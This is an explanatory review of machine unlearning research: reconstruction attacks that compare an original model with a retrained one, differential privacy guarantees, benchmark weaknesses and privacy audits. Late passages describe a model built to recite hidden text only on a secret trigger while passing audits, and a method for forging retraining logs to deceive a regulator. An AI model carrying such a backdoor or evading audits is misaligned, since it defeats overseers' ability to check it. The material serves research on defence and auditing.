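Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, had already rebuilt deleted sentences from trigram models, which predict each word from counts of what followed the previous two. Their attacker queries the model on every three-word sequence before and after the deletion and keeps those whose probability fell. These sequences come from the deleted sentence, and the attacker joins the overlapping ones to rebuild it. Across 1,000 random deletions from a corpus of 42,068 sentences, the attack recovered 97.3% of the deleted sentences word for word.

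Neural language models are harder to attack, because each training sentence affects all the weights and retraining also changes many unrelated predictions. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (2025) describes a way to use the difference between the two models anyway. Xiaoyu Wu, then an intern at Carnegie Mellon, wrote it with Yifei Pang, Terrance Liu and Zhiwei Steven Wu. The final version, presented at NeurIPS 2025, is titled *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*.

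They treat the original model as a blend of the retrained model and an imaginary model that knows only the deleted text. If p is the original model's probability for a possible next token and p′ is the retrained model's, the attack scores the token by

log p′ + w · (log p − log p′)

and picks the token with the highest score. With w = 1 this is simply the original model. A larger w exaggerates whatever the deleted text had changed.

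Suppose a patient's record continues with "asthma". The original model gives "diabetes" a probability of 25% and "asthma" 20%, so on its own it would guess wrong. The retrained model gives them 30% and 10%. With w = 2, the score amounts to p²/p′, which is 0.21 for "diabetes" and 0.40 for "asthma". The attack picks "asthma" because the deleted record had raised that word's probability.

Very unlikely tokens can score high by chance, so the attack first discards any token whose probability under the original model is less than 1/100,000 of the most likely token's.

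The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on a full dataset, then fine-tuned the same pretrained weights again without a random 10% of the data. The retraining is therefore exact only for the fine-tuning data. The attacker knows the beginning of each deleted passage, usually half a sentence, and must produce the rest. The table shows how often the continuation was exactly right. MUSE is a benchmark of BBC news articles, and the biology papers come from the WMDP collection.

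| Deleted text | Model | Retrained model only | Original model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE news | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE news | Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU authors | Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| TOFU authors | Mixtral-8x7B | 1.3% | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
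| Biology papers | Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The deletion worked if judged by the retrained model alone. The gap between the last two columns measures the harm done by the deletion itself, since anyone with the original model could already extract the rest. On the news articles, that gap is 12.3 percentage points for Phi-1.5 but 5.4 for Llama2-7B, which had memorized far more of the text to begin with. When the researchers trained Phi-1.5 for longer, they again found that the retrained model added less when the original had memorized more.

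Deleting more text at once gave little protection, probably because the attacker already knows the beginning of a passage and can use it to work out which deleted text to look for. In regression, the attacker has nothing comparable for separating the records in a batch.

The attacker also has to choose w. The researchers compared the output with the deleted text and found that 2.0 worked well for Phi-1.5 and 1.4 for Llama2-7B. A real attacker wouldn't have the deleted text. They could practice on their own models, but might settle on a worse value.

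The most worrying test used synthetic medical records. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote 1,000 of them, each with a patient's name, date of birth, visit date, symptoms, diagnosis and treatment plan. The researchers deleted 100 and gave the attacker details such as the name and dates. The retrained model reproduced none of the deleted records exactly, the original model reproduced 14%, and the attack with both models reproduced 21%. These details are a more realistic starting point than half a news sentence, because a former employer or an insurer could easily know a patient's name and date of birth. But the model was trained on the records 11 times, while the main tests used two or three passes, the number the paper describes as realistic.

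### Adding noise to the retrained model

As a defense, Xiaoyu Wu and colleagues added random noise to every training step of the retrained model. With enough noise, the attack recovered only about as much as the original model leaked by itself. But the retrained model was then nearly useless, scoring barely higher on the retain set than the pretrained model, which had never seen the data.

The paper presents this as a test of DP-SGD, but DP-SGD also needs a limit on the length of each example's gradient, and the paper describes none. It reports the scale of the noise but no ε, which can't be calculated without that limit. The defense is therefore inspired by differential privacy but not an instance of it.

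Adding noise to the retrained model also could do only limited good, because an attacker can always ignore that model and use the original. No change to the retrained model can therefore push the leakage below the original's own level. The defense reduced leakage as far as that limit allows, but the experiment provides little evidence about how well differential privacy would work if a developer applied it from the start.

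### What differential privacy requires of the two models

Neither of Wu's two papers works out what a private first model would guarantee, but it follows from the definition. Suppose a company trains its first model with ε-differential privacy on data that includes a record r. It then deletes r and trains a second model, by any method, on the remaining data. Compare this with a world in which r was never in the data and the company released two models anyway. The second model has the same training data in both worlds, so r can affect only the first. For every set R of possible pairs of models,

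Pr[pair ∈ R, if r was used and then deleted] ≤ e^ε · Pr[pair ∈ R, if r was never used]

Releasing both models causes the same privacy loss for the deleted record, ε, as releasing the first model alone. At ε = 1, an observer who starts at 50–50 about the record still can't become more than 73% sure after seeing both models. Subtracting one model from the other, or using one to guide the other, is post-processing of the pair and can't raise that limit.

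The people whose records stay are worse off, because their data went into both models. Their privacy loss adds up across releases, so if both models have ε = 1, their total ε is 2. If the company retrains ten times for ten deletion requests, simple addition gives them a total of 11. If the company trains the second model without differential privacy, they have no guarantee.

Adding noise to the second model alone gives the deleted record no such bound, because nothing limits what can be learned from the first model. Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy and note that their attack can be prevented by requiring the entire sequence of released models to be differentially private. To protect only the deleted record, it is enough for the releases that used that record to meet this requirement.

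For a large regression, this protection may reduce accuracy only slightly. One record among n changes the coefficients by an amount of order 1/n, so with hundreds of thousands of records, a little noise can hide any one of them, provided the company caps extreme values first. Language models lose far more performance, as VaultGemma's scores show.

Gao and colleagues instead studied whether an attacker can tell who asked to be deleted. The attacker knows two records that were both in the training data, sees the model before and after one of them is deleted, and has to say which one it was. Random guessing is right half the time. Their attack picks the record on which the model's error rose more. For a model that gives simple right-or-wrong answers, the expected rise equals Feldman's memorization score. For linear regression on two small datasets, of house prices and diabetes, the attack was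 right 99.8% of the time. Against small neural networks, its success ranged from 54% to 93%, depending on the data.

In this test, only the second model's privacy matters. The company trains the first model on both records whichever one it later deletes, so making that model private doesn't help. The second model is trained on only one of them, and if it isn't private, the attacker may be able to tell which. The two possible training sets for the second model differ by one removal and one addition, so if it has ε = 1, the probability of any given result can differ between them by a factor of up to e², and the attacker can be right at most 88% of the time.

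A company may need both kinds of protection. A private first model limits what anyone can learn about whether a former patient's record was ever in a hospital's data. If people already know that the patient was treated there, the patient may still want to hide the deletion request, which requires a private second model. Gao and colleagues conclude that differential privacy with strong enough settings prevents all the attacks in their paper but takes more data and computation. They leave the search for more efficient methods open.

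### Who could have both models

*Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey of the field, calls access to both models "sometimes impractical", especially when outsiders can only send queries. With open-weight models it is easy, because people routinely save copies to fine-tune and the developer can't recall them after a deletion. Anyone who kept the old version can compare it with the new one, even if they had no interest in the person whose data was deleted when they saved it.

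A regression model is exposed even when a company keeps its weights private. A linear model with 20 features has 21 coefficients, which an attacker can solve for using the exact predictions for 21 well-chosen inputs. The attacker only needs to have done this before the deletion.

An attacker needs much more foresight with a language model. Xiaoyu Wu and colleagues suggest that the attacker might have saved the model's token probabilities during an earlier extraction attempt. But the attack needs the original model's probabilities after every new token. Once it picks a token that the attacker had not tried earlier, the saved probabilities no longer apply, and the attacker can no longer query the original model. The researchers acknowledge that the attack may not be possible for closed models or when the attacker saved too little. They measured their success rates with access to both models,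 so the rates probably overstate the danger for a company that only sells access to its model.

Companies also rarely release a new version just to delete data, and other changes might hide the deletion's effect. The researchers tested this by adding unrelated text, on subjects such as law and physics, to the retraining data. Even when they added ten times as much text as was deleted, the attack's success fell only slightly and stayed well above that of an attack using the original model alone. They did not test a new version with a different architecture or a new pretraining run, either of which would change the model's predictions far more than extra fine-tuning data.

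## What tests can and cannot show about forgetting

Developers need evidence that unlearning worked, but attacks can only show that it failed. Extracting a deleted passage shows that the model still contained it, but after a failed attack, a better prompt or a little fine-tuning might still recover the passage. A privacy proof limits what any attack can reveal, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, provided the code does what the proof assumes and the secret is in the records the proof protects.

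A successful attack still needs checking, because the test may have supplied the information it seems to recover. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that some evaluations add so much new information that they re-teach the model. This objection applies most directly to relearning. It doesn't undermine the TOFU results, which had a retrained control, but the tests with Hermione's name and WMDP had none. Feng, Xu and colleagues recommend that tests add as little information as possible and take account of the model's intended use. Most of the group works at Carnegie Mellon, and three of them helped create TOFU.

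Failed attacks are weak evidence partly because most evaluations check only one answer, generated with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Real products usually sample instead. If a model gives the deleted answer 1% of the time, greedy decoding will usually miss it, but someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing it. Once a model samples the first token of a secret, the following tokens can also become much more likely. *Leak@k* (2025) argues that tests should measure how leakage grows with repeated sampling.

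The scoring can also mislead. In one example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), the question was which language an invented author writes in. After unlearning, the probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and the new answer's word overlap with it fell from 1.00 to 0.20, but the new answer still contained the word "English".

### Why a model's weights cannot prove removal

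A regulator might hope to settle the question by inspecting the weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that this can't work, because training with a record and training without it can produce the same weights. Each training step moves the weights by the average gradient of a batch of examples. For a batch of b examples, the chance that this average lies more than a distance t from the average over all possible data is at most

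σ²/(b · t²)

where σ² measures how much the gradients of single examples vary. Large batches therefore all give nearly the same step, and a batch that contains the deleted record usually has a near-twin that doesn't.

A dishonest company could fake a deletion. Suppose the regulator demands a log of the retraining, with the weights at each step and the batch that produced the next ones. The regulator repeats each step and accepts it if the result is within a small tolerance of the logged weights, since different hardware rounds numbers differently. The company takes the log of its original training run and finds every batch that contains the record it was asked to delete. For each one, it tries many random batches without the record and substitutes the one whose step comes closest to the original. The log now describes a run that never used the record, but the model hasn't changed.

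Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged steps produced weights about 0.000001 from the logged ones. The researchers conclude that only the procedure can be audited. This applies to certified unlearning too, because its proof describes what an algorithm does, but someone still has to check that the company ran it.

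It is less clear how easily a real company could get away with this. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under an assumption about the data, that a randomly drawn record can almost never stand in for another unless someone has engineered it to. But *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, describes a forgery that takes less computation. It replaces each deleted example with the most similar remaining one of the same class, and the survey reports that it reliably passes at a tolerance of 0.001. Whether a forgery passes therefore depends heavily on the regulator's tolerance. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation as a remedy, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) develops it using zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. The framework includes defenses against two known kinds of forgery.

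Forging a log also doesn't change the model. If the model could reproduce the record before, it still can, and an outsider who gets it to do so has good evidence against the company's claim.

### High scores without any forgetting

Most researchers rely on benchmarks instead. In *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that 82% of 72 papers from 2024 on unlearning in language models used one set of questions about what the model should forget and another about what it should keep. Pratiksha Thaker, Shengyuan Hu, Virginia Smith and Wu had already worked with Yash Maurya to test how well a model could score on such benchmarks without forgetting anything. In that study, *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024), they did not change the model's weights but used guardrails, meaning instructions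 in the prompt or filters on the questions and answers.

For Harry Potter, the researchers told the model to answer as if it had never known the books, then used GPT-4 to grade 300 answers for familiarity with them. The instruction halved Llama-2-7b's familiarity score, though 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. The instruction worked better on larger models, but it also cut Llama-2-7b's accuracy on HellaSwag from 57.7% to 18.9%.

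On TOFU, the instruction had no effect, but filters worked very well. One used GPT-4 to check whether an answer contained information about any author to be forgotten. It blocked 92% to 98% of the answers it should have blocked, and the model still answered more than 99% of the other questions correctly. The later benchmark paper got better results by searching the question and answer for the authors' full names. When 10% of the authors were to be forgotten, this blocked 99.7% of the answers it should have blocked and none of the others.

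For WMDP, the instruction was "If the query can be used to create a weapon, answer incorrectly." The filter used Llama-2-7b to classify whether a question would suit a general college exam in biology or computer science. If not, the filter instructed the main model to give a random wrong answer. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy in percent. A good method has low scores in the first three columns and a high score in the last (MMLU, a broad exam). The last row comes from the benchmark paper, whose researchers trained a classifier on half of the test questions to recognize the hazardous ones.

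| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 |
| Instruction | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 46.1 |
| Filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 56.6 |
| Classifier | 31.7 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 54.1 |

RMU is clearly best on cybersecurity, but the classifier matches it on biology, and both filters beat it on chemistry, where RMU achieved nothing. Yet the filtered models still have all the hazardous knowledge in their weights. If a name search can nearly solve a benchmark, a high score on it is weak evidence of forgetting.

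Thaker and colleagues assume that users can only query the model through the company's interface and don't try to trick it, and they don't present guardrails as a general solution. A filter may be a reasonable product for a company in that position. They advise researchers to run guardrails as a sanity check on new methods and benchmarks, and to develop measures that can distinguish a filter from a change to the weights.

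### Small changes that alter the verdict

The benchmark paper changed the questions instead of the model. One experiment joined two TOFU questions in a single prompt, the first about an author the model should forget and the second about one it should remember. A model retrained without the first author got the first answer wrong and the second right, as an unlearned model should. A model unlearned by preference optimization, which trains it to refuse, refused to answer either question. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions and then scrambles them, left the whole prompt unscrambled and answered both questions correctly, including the one about the author it should have forgotten. Both methods did well on questions about authors to be remembered when those questions were asked alone. Gradient ascent scored lower overall but was hardly affected by the pairing.

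Another experiment replaced one wrong answer in ordinary exam questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the WMDP forget data. The original model's accuracy generally rose, presumably because the odd option was easy to rule out. The accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU fell by 28%, to near the level of random guessing. RMU had apparently taught the model to fail when certain words appeared, whatever the question was about.

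ECO's classifier for WMDP had learned to rely on an even less relevant cue, the word "college". The testing software put a line naming the topic before each question, and the harmless topics generally included that word, as in "college biology". The classifier used it to separate the two sets perfectly. Without the line, it was right 37% of the time, worse than a coin flip. Feng and colleagues similarly conclude from their own work that many evaluations rely on spurious correlations and can overstate or understate unlearning.

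Hu and colleagues' collection BLUR, which also includes their relearning texts, contains similar pairs built from four existing benchmarks. One prompt contains two numbered questions, "What does Harry see in the Mirror of Erised?" and "What is the name of Iorek Byrnison's kingdom?" The model should have forgotten Harry Potter but should still know Iorek, an armored bear from Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials*.

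They measured how much the answer to the harmless question overlapped with the original model's answer. For all five methods on the three datasets in the main results, the overlap fell by about half or more when the harmless question was paired with a forbidden one. With gradient ascent on Harry Potter, it fell from 0.31 to 0.14. But the paper gives no corresponding score for the original model on the paired questions, so answering two questions at once may account for some of the fall. The researchers call these metrics "far from perfect".

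BLUR also qualifies the result on swapped answers. When the swapped-in answer was drawn at random from a list of forget-set terms, instead of always being "SARS-CoV-2", RMU's accuracy fell from 61% to 50%, while gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB were nearly unaffected. The weakness therefore seems specific to methods like RMU that disrupt the model's internal values.

It is also unclear how a model should answer some questions after unlearning. For example, a user might ask about Botox, which is a suitable treatment for migraines but is also botulinum toxin, a potential weapon. If a model has forgotten a person, answering as a retrained model would may mean inventing false facts about them, while answering "I don't know" may reveal that someone asked for a deletion.

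The benchmark paper recommends that test designers include several question formats, keep some questions secret and specify exactly which data to forget. That data should preferably come from fine-tuning, because retraining then takes little enough compute to provide a real comparison. Papers should also state what the attacker can do, including whether the attacker has the weights or an earlier version of the model. The benchmark paper also recommends treating the removal of particular data's influence as a separate goal from blocking a topic, which it would call censorship or alignment. In the longer run, it favors efficient exact unlearning, formal definitions and "privacy by construction", including differential privacy. BLUR likewise says that no empirical test can guarantee rigorous unlearning.

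### How an audit estimates leakage

The benchmark paper also recommends membership inference as a measure of what a model has retained. For a model trained with differential privacy, a membership test gives a lower bound on ε as well.

Suppose an auditor trains a model many times with a certain record and many times without it, and has a test that looks at each model and says "in" or "out". Let R be the set of models for which the test says "in". The true positive rate, TPR, is the probability of landing in R when the record was used, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the probability when it was not. Differential privacy applies to any set of outputs, so it applies to R:

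TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Subtracting δ, dividing by FPR and taking logarithms gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

If a test catches 10% of true cases with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the ratio of the two rates is 100. When δ = 0, this means ε must be at least ln 100, or about 4.6. A developer who had claimed ε = 2 would have a faulty proof or a bug in the code.

These rates are estimates, and low false positive rates are hard to measure. If the auditor trained 1,000 models of each kind and saw 100 true positives and one false positive, the actual true positive rate could plausibly be as low as 8.5% and the false positive rate as high as 0.47% (one-sided 95% limits), which would lower the bound to about 2.9. Such an audit needs hundreds or thousands of training runs, which is not feasible for a large model.

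The membership test itself also used to be expensive. The best ones trained dozens of "shadow models" to learn how confident a model would be about a given example if it had or hadn't seen it. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, replaced these with a single extra model. The team was the same six people, Wu among them, who later reconstructed deleted records from regressions. Their test works as follows:

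1. Choose an acceptable false positive rate α, such as 1%.
2. Collect examples that the target model did not train on, and record how confident it is in the correct label for each.
3. Train a second model to look at an example and predict the confidence that only a fraction α of similar unseen examples would exceed.
4. For a new record, compare the target model's confidence with this predicted threshold. If it is at or above the threshold, say that the record was in the training data.

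Setting a separate threshold for each example matters because models are confident about easy pictures whether or not they were trained on them. The second model learns these thresholds by minimizing the "pinball loss", which at α = 1% penalizes a prediction that is too low 99 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The expected loss is therefore lowest when unseen examples exceed the predicted threshold 1% of the time.

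On ImageNet, a large set of photos, 97.5% of the new test's "in" verdicts were correct at a 1% false positive rate, if half the records tested were members. The figure for the shadow-model attack, using eight shadow models, was 94.6%. On CIFAR-10, a much smaller set, the figures were 63% for the new test and 83% for the shadow-model attack, perhaps because the new test's second model had too few examples to learn from. These rates can't be used directly in the formula for ε, because they describe many records in one trained model, while the formula requires rates across many models trained with and without one record.

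*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) shows how to audit a model without the repeated training. The auditor creates many test records, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After a single run, the auditor guesses "in" for the canaries on which the model does best and "out" for those on which it does worst, and can skip the rest. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, each guess can be right at most 73% of the time, the same limit as for the observer who starts at 50–50. If 85 of 100 guesses are right, ε is almost certainly above 1, since the chance of doing so well at ε = 1 is less than 1%.

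In *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025) used the quantile test to rank the canaries. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD and looked only at the final model. With 47,500 training images and 5,000 canaries, half of them used in training, the average lower bound rose from 0.21 to 0.25. With smaller training sets, it nearly tripled in some cases but never exceeded about 0.5. Like earlier researchers, they tried many different numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which makes the bounds look somewhat stronger than they are.

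In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) improved the canaries. They treated every pixel of every canary as adjustable and calculated how changing it would affect the result of a whole training run. They did this with a small non-private network, then put the finished canaries into the training data of larger private ones. In some settings, the lower bound was more than twice as high as with ordinary canaries.

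Both papers, by groups that include Wu, audit private training and do not certify unlearning. If an audit gives a lower bound of 0.5 on ε, the true value could still be far higher, and only a proof gives an upper limit. The canaries also measure what training leaks about records that were used and that no one has tried to delete. Auditing unlearning methods is a separate line of work, which includes *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026).

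One-run audits also require control over the training data, so an outsider can't perform one on a finished model. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) estimates leakage after release by comparing records known to have been in the training data with others known not to have been. Because the records weren't randomly assigned to these groups, the groups may differ in other ways, and the method has to correct for this.

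### What loss-based audits can miss

Audits of language models usually measure the probability the model assigns to a record's own text. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, show that this measure can fail in both directions. They construct one model that has memorized a text by this measure, although no one can extract it, and another that shows no memorization by this measure but recites a text in full. The second model recites the text only in response to a secret trigger and behaves normally when given the text's beginning. In their tests on models with billions of parameters, one prompt with the trigger recovered the text word for word, while the standard audits found nothing wrong.

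This is a serious problem for a regulator facing a dishonest developer, but less so for ordinary mistakes. Hiding the text requires control of the training run, and adding documents to someone else's data is not enough. The hiding also fails if the model trains on the text itself in the usual way. Still, the result supports the benchmark paper's warning about relying on one kind of query, and it qualifies that paper's recommendation of membership inference. The quantile test also scores the model's confidence on the record itself, so a version for language models would probably miss hidden text too.

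Differential privacy also covers the trigger, and Che and colleagues use this to derive a limit on extraction. If an attacker could guess a secret with probability κ without the record, then at ε = 1 and δ = 0 the chance of extracting it is at most about 2.7κ when κ is small. A random four-digit PIN stays well protected, with at most about 2.7 chances in 10,000 of extraction in a single guess. But if an outsider could guess a diagnosis one time in four, an attacker might extract it up to 68% of the time.
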